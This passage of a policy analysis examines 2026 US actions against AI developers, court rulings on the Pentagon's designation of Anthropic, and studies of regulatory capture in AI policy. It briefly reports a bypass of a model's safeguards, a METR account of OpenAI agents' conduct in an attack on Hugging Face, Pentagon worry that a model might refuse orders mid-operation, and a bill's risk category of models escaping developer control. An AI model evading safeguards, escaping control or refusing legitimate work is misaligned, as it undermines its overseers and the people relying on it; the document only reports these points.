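Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious part of Amazon's findings, which supports its view of the flaw. It also reported that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did say this about the old safeguards, the case for the order looks weak, though this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion. Officials did not have two weeks of test results on June 12, however, and a short suspension while they checked would have been easier to defend than the 18-day one.

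### The terms for lifting the controls

Lutnick restored access in stages. On June 26 he wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that, by the company's own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

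Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for a request;
- work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also announced that it would give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, and provide computing power for government research.

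Much of this fits the theory of responsive regulation. Officials began with a request, escalated when Amodei did not agree, eased the penalty as the company cooperated, and kept the threat in reserve. They gained better access than before. Anthropic kept cooperating despite a severe penalty, as Scholz's game would predict for a company that will need the government's goodwill for years. The stakes were unusually high because Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, was preparing to list its shares (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

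The escalation fits responsive regulation much less well. Officials went from phone calls to something close to suspending a licence in about a day, partly because American law gave them no smaller penalty for this kind of problem. The model lets officials skip steps when the danger is grave, but they should then be able to show that it was. The government also relied on a report from one private company, so it did better on the power to act than on independent judgement.

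Nobody had told developers how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act, and this was the worst departure from the theory. A developer that expects the government to shut down its best product over a minor flaw has a reason not to look for flaws. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could make companies less open with the government.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments start by requiring developers to follow broad safety principles, since no one yet knows enough to write detailed rules. Governments would closely supervise how developers follow the principles, build up expert staff, and add specific rules as officials learned more. This approach would also leave companies uncertain about details, but they would have a legal duty to refer to and a regulator to ask, neither of which Anthropic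 had on June 12.

### The negotiated release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI agreed in late June to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers without being ordered to. But an administration official had already told Axios that any future model above Mythos's level would need to go through the government before release, so OpenAI could guess that refusing might have consequences.

A credible penalty is supposed to work this way, with one company's punishment making the next company more likely to agree to a request. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed out of fear. It had its own reasons to keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, and Altman later told CNBC that the talks were "a very productive process".

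Axios reported that when OpenAI announced the general release in July, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. Lutnick had been less careful about Fable 5. In a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

The White House had a good legal reason for its wording, because Trump's June 2 order on AI testing cannot serve as a basis for government approval of models. The wording also left OpenAI responsible if GPT-5.6 caused any harm. But if the government never made a decision, OpenAI had nothing to appeal, and the next developer had no precedent to consult. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained that the process was confusing the country and the developers.

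### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it insisted on being able to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million.

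On February 27, 2026, after the talks broke down, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The label had historically been reserved for foreign adversaries (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). Defense contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. Hegseth formally relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

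In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, which violated the First Amendment. The company had also had no chance to respond before the government blacklisted it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports two findings that damaged the Pentagon's case:

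- The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could keep secret access to Claude after installing it in a national security system, but Lin found that the company had no such access.
- Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its technology.

A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

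Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. In practice, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors did for it, but the ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

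On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

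### Oversight of risk or punishment of a supplier

The Pentagon had reason to worry that an army planning around one model could be in serious trouble if the model refused an instruction in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon could have dealt with this by ending the contract and buying from another supplier, and no court would have stopped it.

The designation is hard to call oversight of AI risk, because the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to remove safety restrictions, and a regulator worried about a model's dangers would normally ask for more. The label also extended to other companies' use of Claude, and Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". On this evidence, the designation was mostly punishment in a contract dispute, whatever the appeals court finally decides about its legality.

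The June export order is harder to classify. Sacks denied that it was related to the Pentagon dispute, and the government lifted it once Anthropic changed its safeguards, which suggests that officials cared about the flaw. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme concern for national security.

Anthropic's candour about risk also became an argument against the company. After the June order, the security researcher Peter Girnus said that a company which describes its product "as a munition" should expect a government to believe it. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon in court in November by citing Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI. Former security officials, including the former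 CIA director Leon Panetta, took Anthropic's side. If warnings about a product make it easier for the government to punish its developer, other developers may give fewer warnings.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and publicly confirmed the investigation at the end of September. On October 14 it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios first reported. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency also asked for marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives and documents from other AI companies. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more.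 The subpoenas contain no allegation that either company broke the law.

The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It generally can't fine a company for a first offence under that ban, but it can obtain an order and then seek large penalties if the company breaks the order, as the FTC did with Facebook in 2019. This is fairly close to the pyramid, since a company gets a clear instruction before it faces a heavy fine.

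Consumer protection law fits some AI risks better than others. Hugging Face was not a consumer that OpenAI had misled, so the FTC may have to concentrate on whether the companies described their safeguards accurately to customers. That focus would make safety claims more trustworthy, but a developer that promised nothing about safety would face less risk of a penalty than one that promised a lot and fell short.

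The agency's independence is also open to question. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which Engadget thought was more interested in American leadership in AI than in regulation.

### Legal basis, reasons, proportion and appeal

A government can be right about a danger and still use its powers badly. A company or the public can check some of the four acts much better than others.

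| Act | Legal basis | Published reasons | Proportion | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export law, though lawyers dispute whether it applies | None from the government, though the letter leaked | Poor, since every user lost access | Very limited |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None, since it was a request | None in any detail | Reasonable if the danger was real | None |
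| Pentagon designation | Two procurement laws, with conflicting rulings | Partly, through court records | Poor, since the Pentagon could simply have changed supplier | Two courts, with a rehearing request pending in one |
| FTC subpoenas | Consumer protection law | Only in outline | Good so far, since they only demand information | To the agency, then in court |

The export order had the most inventive legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that particular exports need a licence because foreign military intelligence might get them. Just Security reported that the department had often sent private letters of this kind to companies selling chips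 to China, and noted that the government had published neither the order nor the reasons for it.

A chatbot user in London receives only a model's answers, whereas exported chips physically leave the country. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, argued that using a model through a website is not an export. He thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not have restricted chatbot access, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. A Harvard Law Review blog essay raised a similar problem, since the letter covered the models themselves and the Commerce Department had said that merely potential access to controlled material does not count as releasing it.

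In a June 18 letter, members of Congress also questioned the procedure, asking whether the Commerce Department had consulted other agencies and given public notice before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no other agency had conducted a review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

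Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, so no court reviewed any of this. The law behind the order exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a lawsuit would have been difficult and probably slower than the talks.

The order was disproportionate mainly because it did not match the flaw. Amazon had bypassed safeguards on Fable 5, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which was open only to selected partners and had fewer safeguards by design. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred Anthropic's own foreign engineers from it. Al Carns, a member of parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers lost a model they had been using. Some European lawmakers began to speak of an American "kill switch".

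### Comparison with the jawboning of platforms

Of these acts, the request to OpenAI most resembles the jawboning of social media platforms, but the threat behind it was more credible. Officials who contacted Facebook could hint at changes to Section 230, which only Congress could make. By the time officials spoke to OpenAI, the Commerce Department had already taken Anthropic's best models off the market in an evening.

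Some differences also favour OpenAI. It told the public about the request at the time, whereas most of the pressure on platforms came out later through lawsuits and congressional inquiries. Officials were worried about a model's hacking ability, not anyone's opinions, so the request raised fewer free speech problems than a demand to delete posts.

A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June would still have had trouble challenging the delay, because she would have faced the same standing problem as the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's designation because Hegseth had put it in writing and named the company. Anthropic's lawsuit also led to public court findings about officials' motives, and there have been no such findings about the GPT-5.6 talks.

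## Regulatory capture: how to recognise it and what studies of AI policy find

Critics of cooperation between officials and AI developers worry that companies will end up writing the rules that are supposed to restrain them, and Marcus warned the Senate about this in 2023. The worry persists even though a government that can take a developer's best models off the market in an evening doesn't seem to be under the industry's control. Commentators now use the word "capture" for almost any AI policy that a company likes, which makes the charge nearly impossible to test.

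### What capture means

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it mainly benefits them, because the state can do things that companies can't alone, such as keeping competitors out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had allowed no new major carriers since 1938.

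Industries often win contests over regulation because each company has more at stake than each customer. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out new AI companies and lets three established ones charge 100 million customers an extra $2 a year. Each customer loses too little to write to a senator about, while each company gains about $67 million a year, enough to pay for many lobbyists.

Ernesto Dal Bó's review of the research, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), gives a narrow definition and a broad one. Under the narrow definition, capture occurs when regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The broad definition, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, covers any process in which "special interests affect state intervention". A children's charity that persuades a parliament to pass a safety law would fit the broad definition, so a process can meet it without anything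 having gone wrong.

Lobbying, expertise and honest agreement can all lead to the same rule as capture. Suppose an agency plans to test every new model for 30 days, a developer asks for 10, and the final rule requires 10.

- Asking for the shorter period is lobbying, whatever the agency decides.
- If the developer's engineers showed that the tests take six days, and agency staff checked this for themselves, the agency made use of the company's expertise.
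- If officials had already concluded that 10 days were enough, they and the company honestly agreed.
- If officials still believed the public needed 30 days, but gave way because they hoped for jobs at the company or feared its campaign money, the company captured the rule.

It is harder to classify officials who sincerely favour 10 days because nearly everyone they talk to works for a developer. Scholars usually count this as capture too, and call it cultural or information capture. It may be the most likely kind in AI, where most experts work for the companies.

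### Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, thought that scholars diagnosed capture too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) they and their contributors set a higher standard. Anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

1. a defensible account of what the public interest required;
2. a shift in policy away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted;
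3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

To show capture in the case of the 30-day test, a critic would need a reason to think that 30 days served the public better than 10, a record of the agency's original plan, and evidence, such as emails or meeting notes, that the company's pressure changed that plan. Showing that the company liked the result would not be enough.

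Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all. Under weak capture, the industry has made the regulation worse, but the public still gains something from it, so abolishing the agency would leave the public worse off.

In Stigler's account, companies want strict rules that hurt their competitors. Carpenter describes the opposite, which he calls corrosive capture, where companies push to weaken or remove rules. Critics who allege capture in AI policy therefore need to say which kind they mean. Sacks accuses Anthropic of the first kind, while most academic critics of the industry fear the second.

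### How companies influence AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people who follow AI policy closely how companies influence it. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans who worked in Congress or had recently left it, or who worked at universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

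| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, testify | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who may influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what officials get to know | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
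| Donations and gifts | Give money to campaigns, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Private threats | Threaten officials with lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

Most interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy at the time, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Most feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which Stigler's theory would predict and Sacks alleges.

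The interviews also show why expertise and influence are hard to separate. A former congressional staffer described a hearing where former senior officials testified for a cryptocurrency exchange. They mixed useful information with points that suited the company.

Wei and colleagues interviewed only 17 experts, chosen partly because they were easy to reach. The counts measure how often these experts thought of a channel, which may differ greatly from how well it works. Some of the answers are also out of date. Wei and colleagues list weak federal rules that override state ones as a possible result of capture, in a category they call governance structures. None of their interviewees thought companies were then pursuing anything in that category, but within about a year companies were asking the federal government to override state laws.

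Public records support what the interviewees said about the scale of lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels that year, 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI were with industry. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times its 2023 figure. Meta reported about $24 million, though that covers every subject it lobbies on.

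Much larger sums now go into elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year on candidates who prefer lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped found Leading the Future. Brockman supported it personally, whereas Anthropic's donation came from the company.

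The two groups took opposite sides in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI safety, and Public First's side supported him. A campaign against a legislator who wrote a safety law may discourage others from writing one, even if that legislator wins. This is a plausible route to corrosive capture, but proving it would require finding legislators who dropped a bill for that reason.

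People also move between companies and government. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who was known as a critic of the technology industry, later helped found the AI developer Mistral. He lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, went to work for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's private forums on AI. The French case is better evidence than the American one because it connects a particular person to a specific legal provision. However, the French government had its own reasons to protect a promising French company.

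### Capture in news reports and public comments

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to survey the whole subject. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits, and the other 25 came from the researchers' own collection.

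Two researchers read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. Their choices matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped partly for 44, and did not overlap for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on 249 instances, with at least one mechanism in 89 articles. About half the articles also contained an argument that might justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

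The low initial agreement suggests that some of the mechanisms are hard to recognise. The results also depended heavily on the source of the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters articles, a gap to be expected when people set out to collect articles about capture.

Some of the 27 mechanisms would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that breaks copyright law has not changed the law or the way officials apply it. A government that repeats an industry's argument may simply agree with it. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they say they do not measure how much of it occurs. Their list is a useful guide to where investigators might look for it.

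*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines one channel much more closely, the written comments that American agencies usually invite from anyone before they make a rule. Critics fear that companies use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 government requests related to AI and counted the sources each comment cited.

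Companies cited fewer sources than most other organisations, and only private individuals cited fewer than companies. For comments of the same length, government bodies, universities, campaign groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as individual companies did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did.

Campaign groups, as well as companies, promoted their own research. Of all the citations to a commenter's own work, 55% came from 38 organisations, and more of these were campaign groups than companies. When companies cited themselves, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

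This is good evidence against one version of information capture, but weak evidence about influence. A short letter from OpenAI with no footnotes might influence officials more than a university's 40-page submission. Many of the requests had not led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not check whose advice officials took. They cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies often mention comments without changing the rule's text in response.

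### Safety research as an argument against regulation

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use safety work itself to influence regulation. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. For example, a messaging company can avoid a law by encrypting its users' conversations, which protects their privacy but also spares the company the cost of handing those conversations to investigators.

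When they turn to changing the law, they focus on evaluations, the tests that developers and governments run on models. Companies call evaluations rigorous, which suggests that the public can rely on voluntary safety frameworks. Companies also call the science of evaluation young, which suggests that lawmakers should wait. In a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the field's immaturity was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

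Both descriptions can be true at once. A test can reliably show that one model writes working attack code but be unable to prove that another model is safe. Yew and Judge argue that officials who look only at whether a safety technique works may miss how it helps a company's legal position. They do not claim that such techniques are necessarily ineffective or that companies are insincere about them.

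Anthropic changed its position in June 2026, when Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). That makes his 2024 letter look more sincere, because a company using "too early" only as an excuse would presumably keep using it. However, his company also benefited from two years without binding rules.

Yew and Judge's example of open models comes closest to showing an effect on law. In 2021, Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law contains an exemption for it. But academic and volunteer developers also wanted the exemption, so it is hard to say how much Google's request contributed.

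The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* similarly argues that the first American testing agreements prove industry had persuaded the government to follow its lead. This seems too strong, because an official with her own test results depends less on what a company tells her than one without them. The criticism is stronger when testing substitutes for the power to act on the results.

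### METR and the independence of evaluators

Outside evaluators could reduce governments' dependence on companies, but only if the evaluators are themselves independent of those companies. Wei and colleagues warn that companies can capture private bodies that do a regulator's work, including auditors. Yew and Judge compare AI evaluators with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies had a reason to rate bonds generously because the banks that issued the bonds paid their fees.

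METR is the hardest test of this comparison, since Anthropic is now giving a METR team employee-like access to examine its systems. Doubts about METR's independence come mainly from its ties to developers and its reliance on them for access, rather than from fees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and many of its staff belong to the same small professional world as the people whose models they evaluate. METR also can't examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission, which gives it a reason to avoid offending developers.

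METR responds that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and depends on donations. This answers the comparison with rating agencies fairly well but leaves the problem of access, because METR still accepts free model access and computing credits, which it would struggle to do without. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR seems to have had more freedom over what it concluded than over what it could see. It described the behaviour of OpenAI's agents at length and in unflattering detail, but OpenAI decided which seven days METR would examine.

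### How far the studies meet the standard

| Study | Account of the public interest | Shift in policy | Industry action as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Partial, since interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation | None shown, and most interviewees saw no capture yet | Shows channels of influence, but not their effects |
| Birhane and colleagues | Broad, and mostly assumed | Not measured | Shows reported actions, but not their effects |
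| Tran and colleagues | Not attempted | Not measured | Shows what companies submitted, but not its effect |
| Yew and Judge | Partial, with a preference for binding rules | A few examples, such as the open-source exemption | Plausible, but not tested |

Together, the four studies give good evidence that companies have many ways to influence AI policy and use them, but much weaker evidence that companies have moved policy away from the public interest. None of the studies proves capture, and none was designed to do so.

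The hardest part of capture to prove is that industry influence caused a policy, because governments have their own reasons to go easy on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief among policymakers since 2022 that removing safety oversight will make their country secure by helping it win the race for AI. Abiri thinks this belief is badly mistaken. But a president who sincerely holds it may reject a safety law that every company would have accepted, which would be bad policy but not capture. Companies may also encourage the belief. In one of Wei and colleagues' interviews, grantmakers at a foundation described companies telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China.

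OpenAI's proposal to the White House in March 2025 shows how hard it is to separate the two. The company suggested a voluntary partnership in which developers would give the federal government access to models and knowledge in exchange for relief from state AI laws. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year. Companies rarely state so openly what they want in return for cooperating.

Companies' first attempt to get that relief failed. A Republican proposal in Congress would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Several large technology companies lobbied for it, but Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

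The order moved policy towards what OpenAI had asked for, and OpenAI had clearly worked for that result. To establish capture, a critic would still have to show that state laws served the public better than a single national policy, and that Trump would not have signed the order without OpenAI's efforts. He had promised to remove obstacles to American AI before OpenAI made its proposal. The Senate vote also suggests that the industry had limited influence over Congress, at least when it asked for something so sweeping.

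### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has gone further than most companies by drafting a bill on frontier AI. Politico reported on October 16, 2026, that the company had been showing the draft to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

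Four provisions have attracted most of the suspicion, or seem likely to:

- *Size.* The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
- *Grounds for blocking a model.* There must be a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.
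- *Who can act.* Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The draft bars every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model.
- *State law.* The draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reported.

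#### The case that the draft is an attempt at capture

Anthropic wrote a draft AI bill that it would have to obey itself, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* pointed out. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how large technology companies present their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that some competitors will struggle to meet it. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and reports on its models, and works with outside evaluators, so most of the duties in the draft would cost it little.

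The grounds for blocking a model are narrow. A judge might have to decide whether a 2% chance of a $20 billion cyberattack is an "imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage. If the judge decided it was not, the model would go on sale. A model likely to drive a few dozen teenagers to suicide would not qualify for blocking, because the risk would not come from any of the three permitted causes.

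The restriction on other agencies perhaps looks the most self-interested of the provisions. On June 10, 2026, Amodei proposed a federal agency that could block dangerous models. Two days later the Commerce Department suspended two of Anthropic's models without going to court. In October the company was circulating a draft that would require the department to persuade a judge before suspending a model. Under the draft, the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company in February, would have no power to suspend models.

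The override of state law is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier statements. In June it asked Congress not to block state AI rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law, according to the Miami Herald. Whether the draft meets that standard is debatable. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House that summer. In November Amodei wrote that states should remain free to go further in most areas, but the draft overrides them in three central ones.

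#### The case that the draft serves the public

No federal law required any of these things in October 2026. The draft would turn several voluntary commitments into legal duties and give the government a way to block a model. Trump's June order had specifically ruled out using its testing process to do that. Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done".

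The size thresholds are the opposite of what Stigler's theory would predict, since they exempt small competitors and cover Anthropic, whose revenue is far above $500 million.

Anthropic also didn't invent most of the other provisions. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for and report. An earlier bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, closely follows the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That draft also gives the Commerce Department the main role and would provide CAISI with $100 million a year, as IAPP's *A View from DC* reported.

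Others have also proposed overriding state law. The House draft would override state laws on the development of models for three years, but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, made a similar proposal in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* (2025), combining federal transparency rules with a three-year pause on certain kinds of state AI law. People who don't work for a developer can evidently reach this position independently, although that doesn't make it right. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the House draft the best federal framework so far but thought its override of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

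Requiring a judge's approval would also benefit the public. In June the government published no reasons for its order, and Anthropic had almost no way to appeal. A judge would hear both sides, and other developers could learn from her decision what to expect. If one department were responsible, companies would also avoid dealing with several agencies that disagreed.

#### Applying the standard

The draft does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress has not passed it and so policy has not shifted. If Congress did pass it, whether it met the standard would depend on what it was compared with. The draft is an improvement on having no federal law. It could be a step backwards in California, New York and Illinois if the federal duties were weaker than the state ones they replaced. If Bullock is right, it would shift policy towards the industry compared with the FRONTIER Act.

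Weak capture is the most plausible charge for the future. Suppose Congress were about to pass the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic successfully lobbied it to pass the company's text instead. The public would still be better protected than in October 2026, but less protected than it would have been without Anthropic's influence. Proving this would take records of who asked for which change, which few legislators keep or publish.

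There is some evidence that Anthropic can affect the timing of a bill. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on an AI safety bill, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that sources considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. That autumn, disagreements with Anthropic delayed the senators' agreement, according to unnamed sources relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*. If that is accurate, the company had considerable influence over the talks. But it might have been pushing for either a stronger or a weaker bill, and only pushing for a weaker one would suggest capture.

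If I were a legislator, I would question the bar on other agencies first. The size thresholds and the definition of risk have good explanations that do not depend on Anthropic's interests. Making one department responsible is also sensible, but it does not require a law that stops every other part of the government from acting in an emergency.

### Whether companies that disagree can capture a regulator

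Capture is easiest when the companies in an industry agree on policy. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments tend to defer to it. But AI developers often disagree. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported the AI safety provisions of a state bill and OpenAI objected to them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

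Disagreement between AI companies helps officials judge what each company tells them. If OpenAI tells a legislator that a reporting rule is unworkable and Anthropic tells her that it already complies, she has a reason to doubt OpenAI's claim that OpenAI would not have given her. A company also has a reason to expose its rival's weak arguments. The federal government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes it especially hard to argue that the company had captured the government.

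Part of an industry can capture a rule even when the industry is divided. Stigler studied how railways used state limits on lorry weights against competing road hauliers. Likewise, a group of AI companies that wins an argument about open models or state laws may get a rule that suits it at the expense of its rivals and the public.

Moral allies can make regulatory capture harder to see. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because they sold more when the shops were shut. In Massachusetts, the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project supported the bill alongside Anthropic. Their support is some evidence that the bill served the public, but Yandle's example shows that sincere allies do not rule out a commercial motive, and that such a motive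 does not make a rule bad.

Companies can also disagree in public about one question while sharing an interest in keeping other questions off the agenda. OpenAI and Anthropic argue about how strictly governments should treat catastrophic risks. Voters more often raise job losses, data centres near their homes and the effects of chatbots on children, and neither company has run a comparable campaign for state laws on those subjects. Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised agenda-setting more often than any other channel. A legislator who hears from both companies may still conclude that catastrophic risk is the main issue she has to decide.

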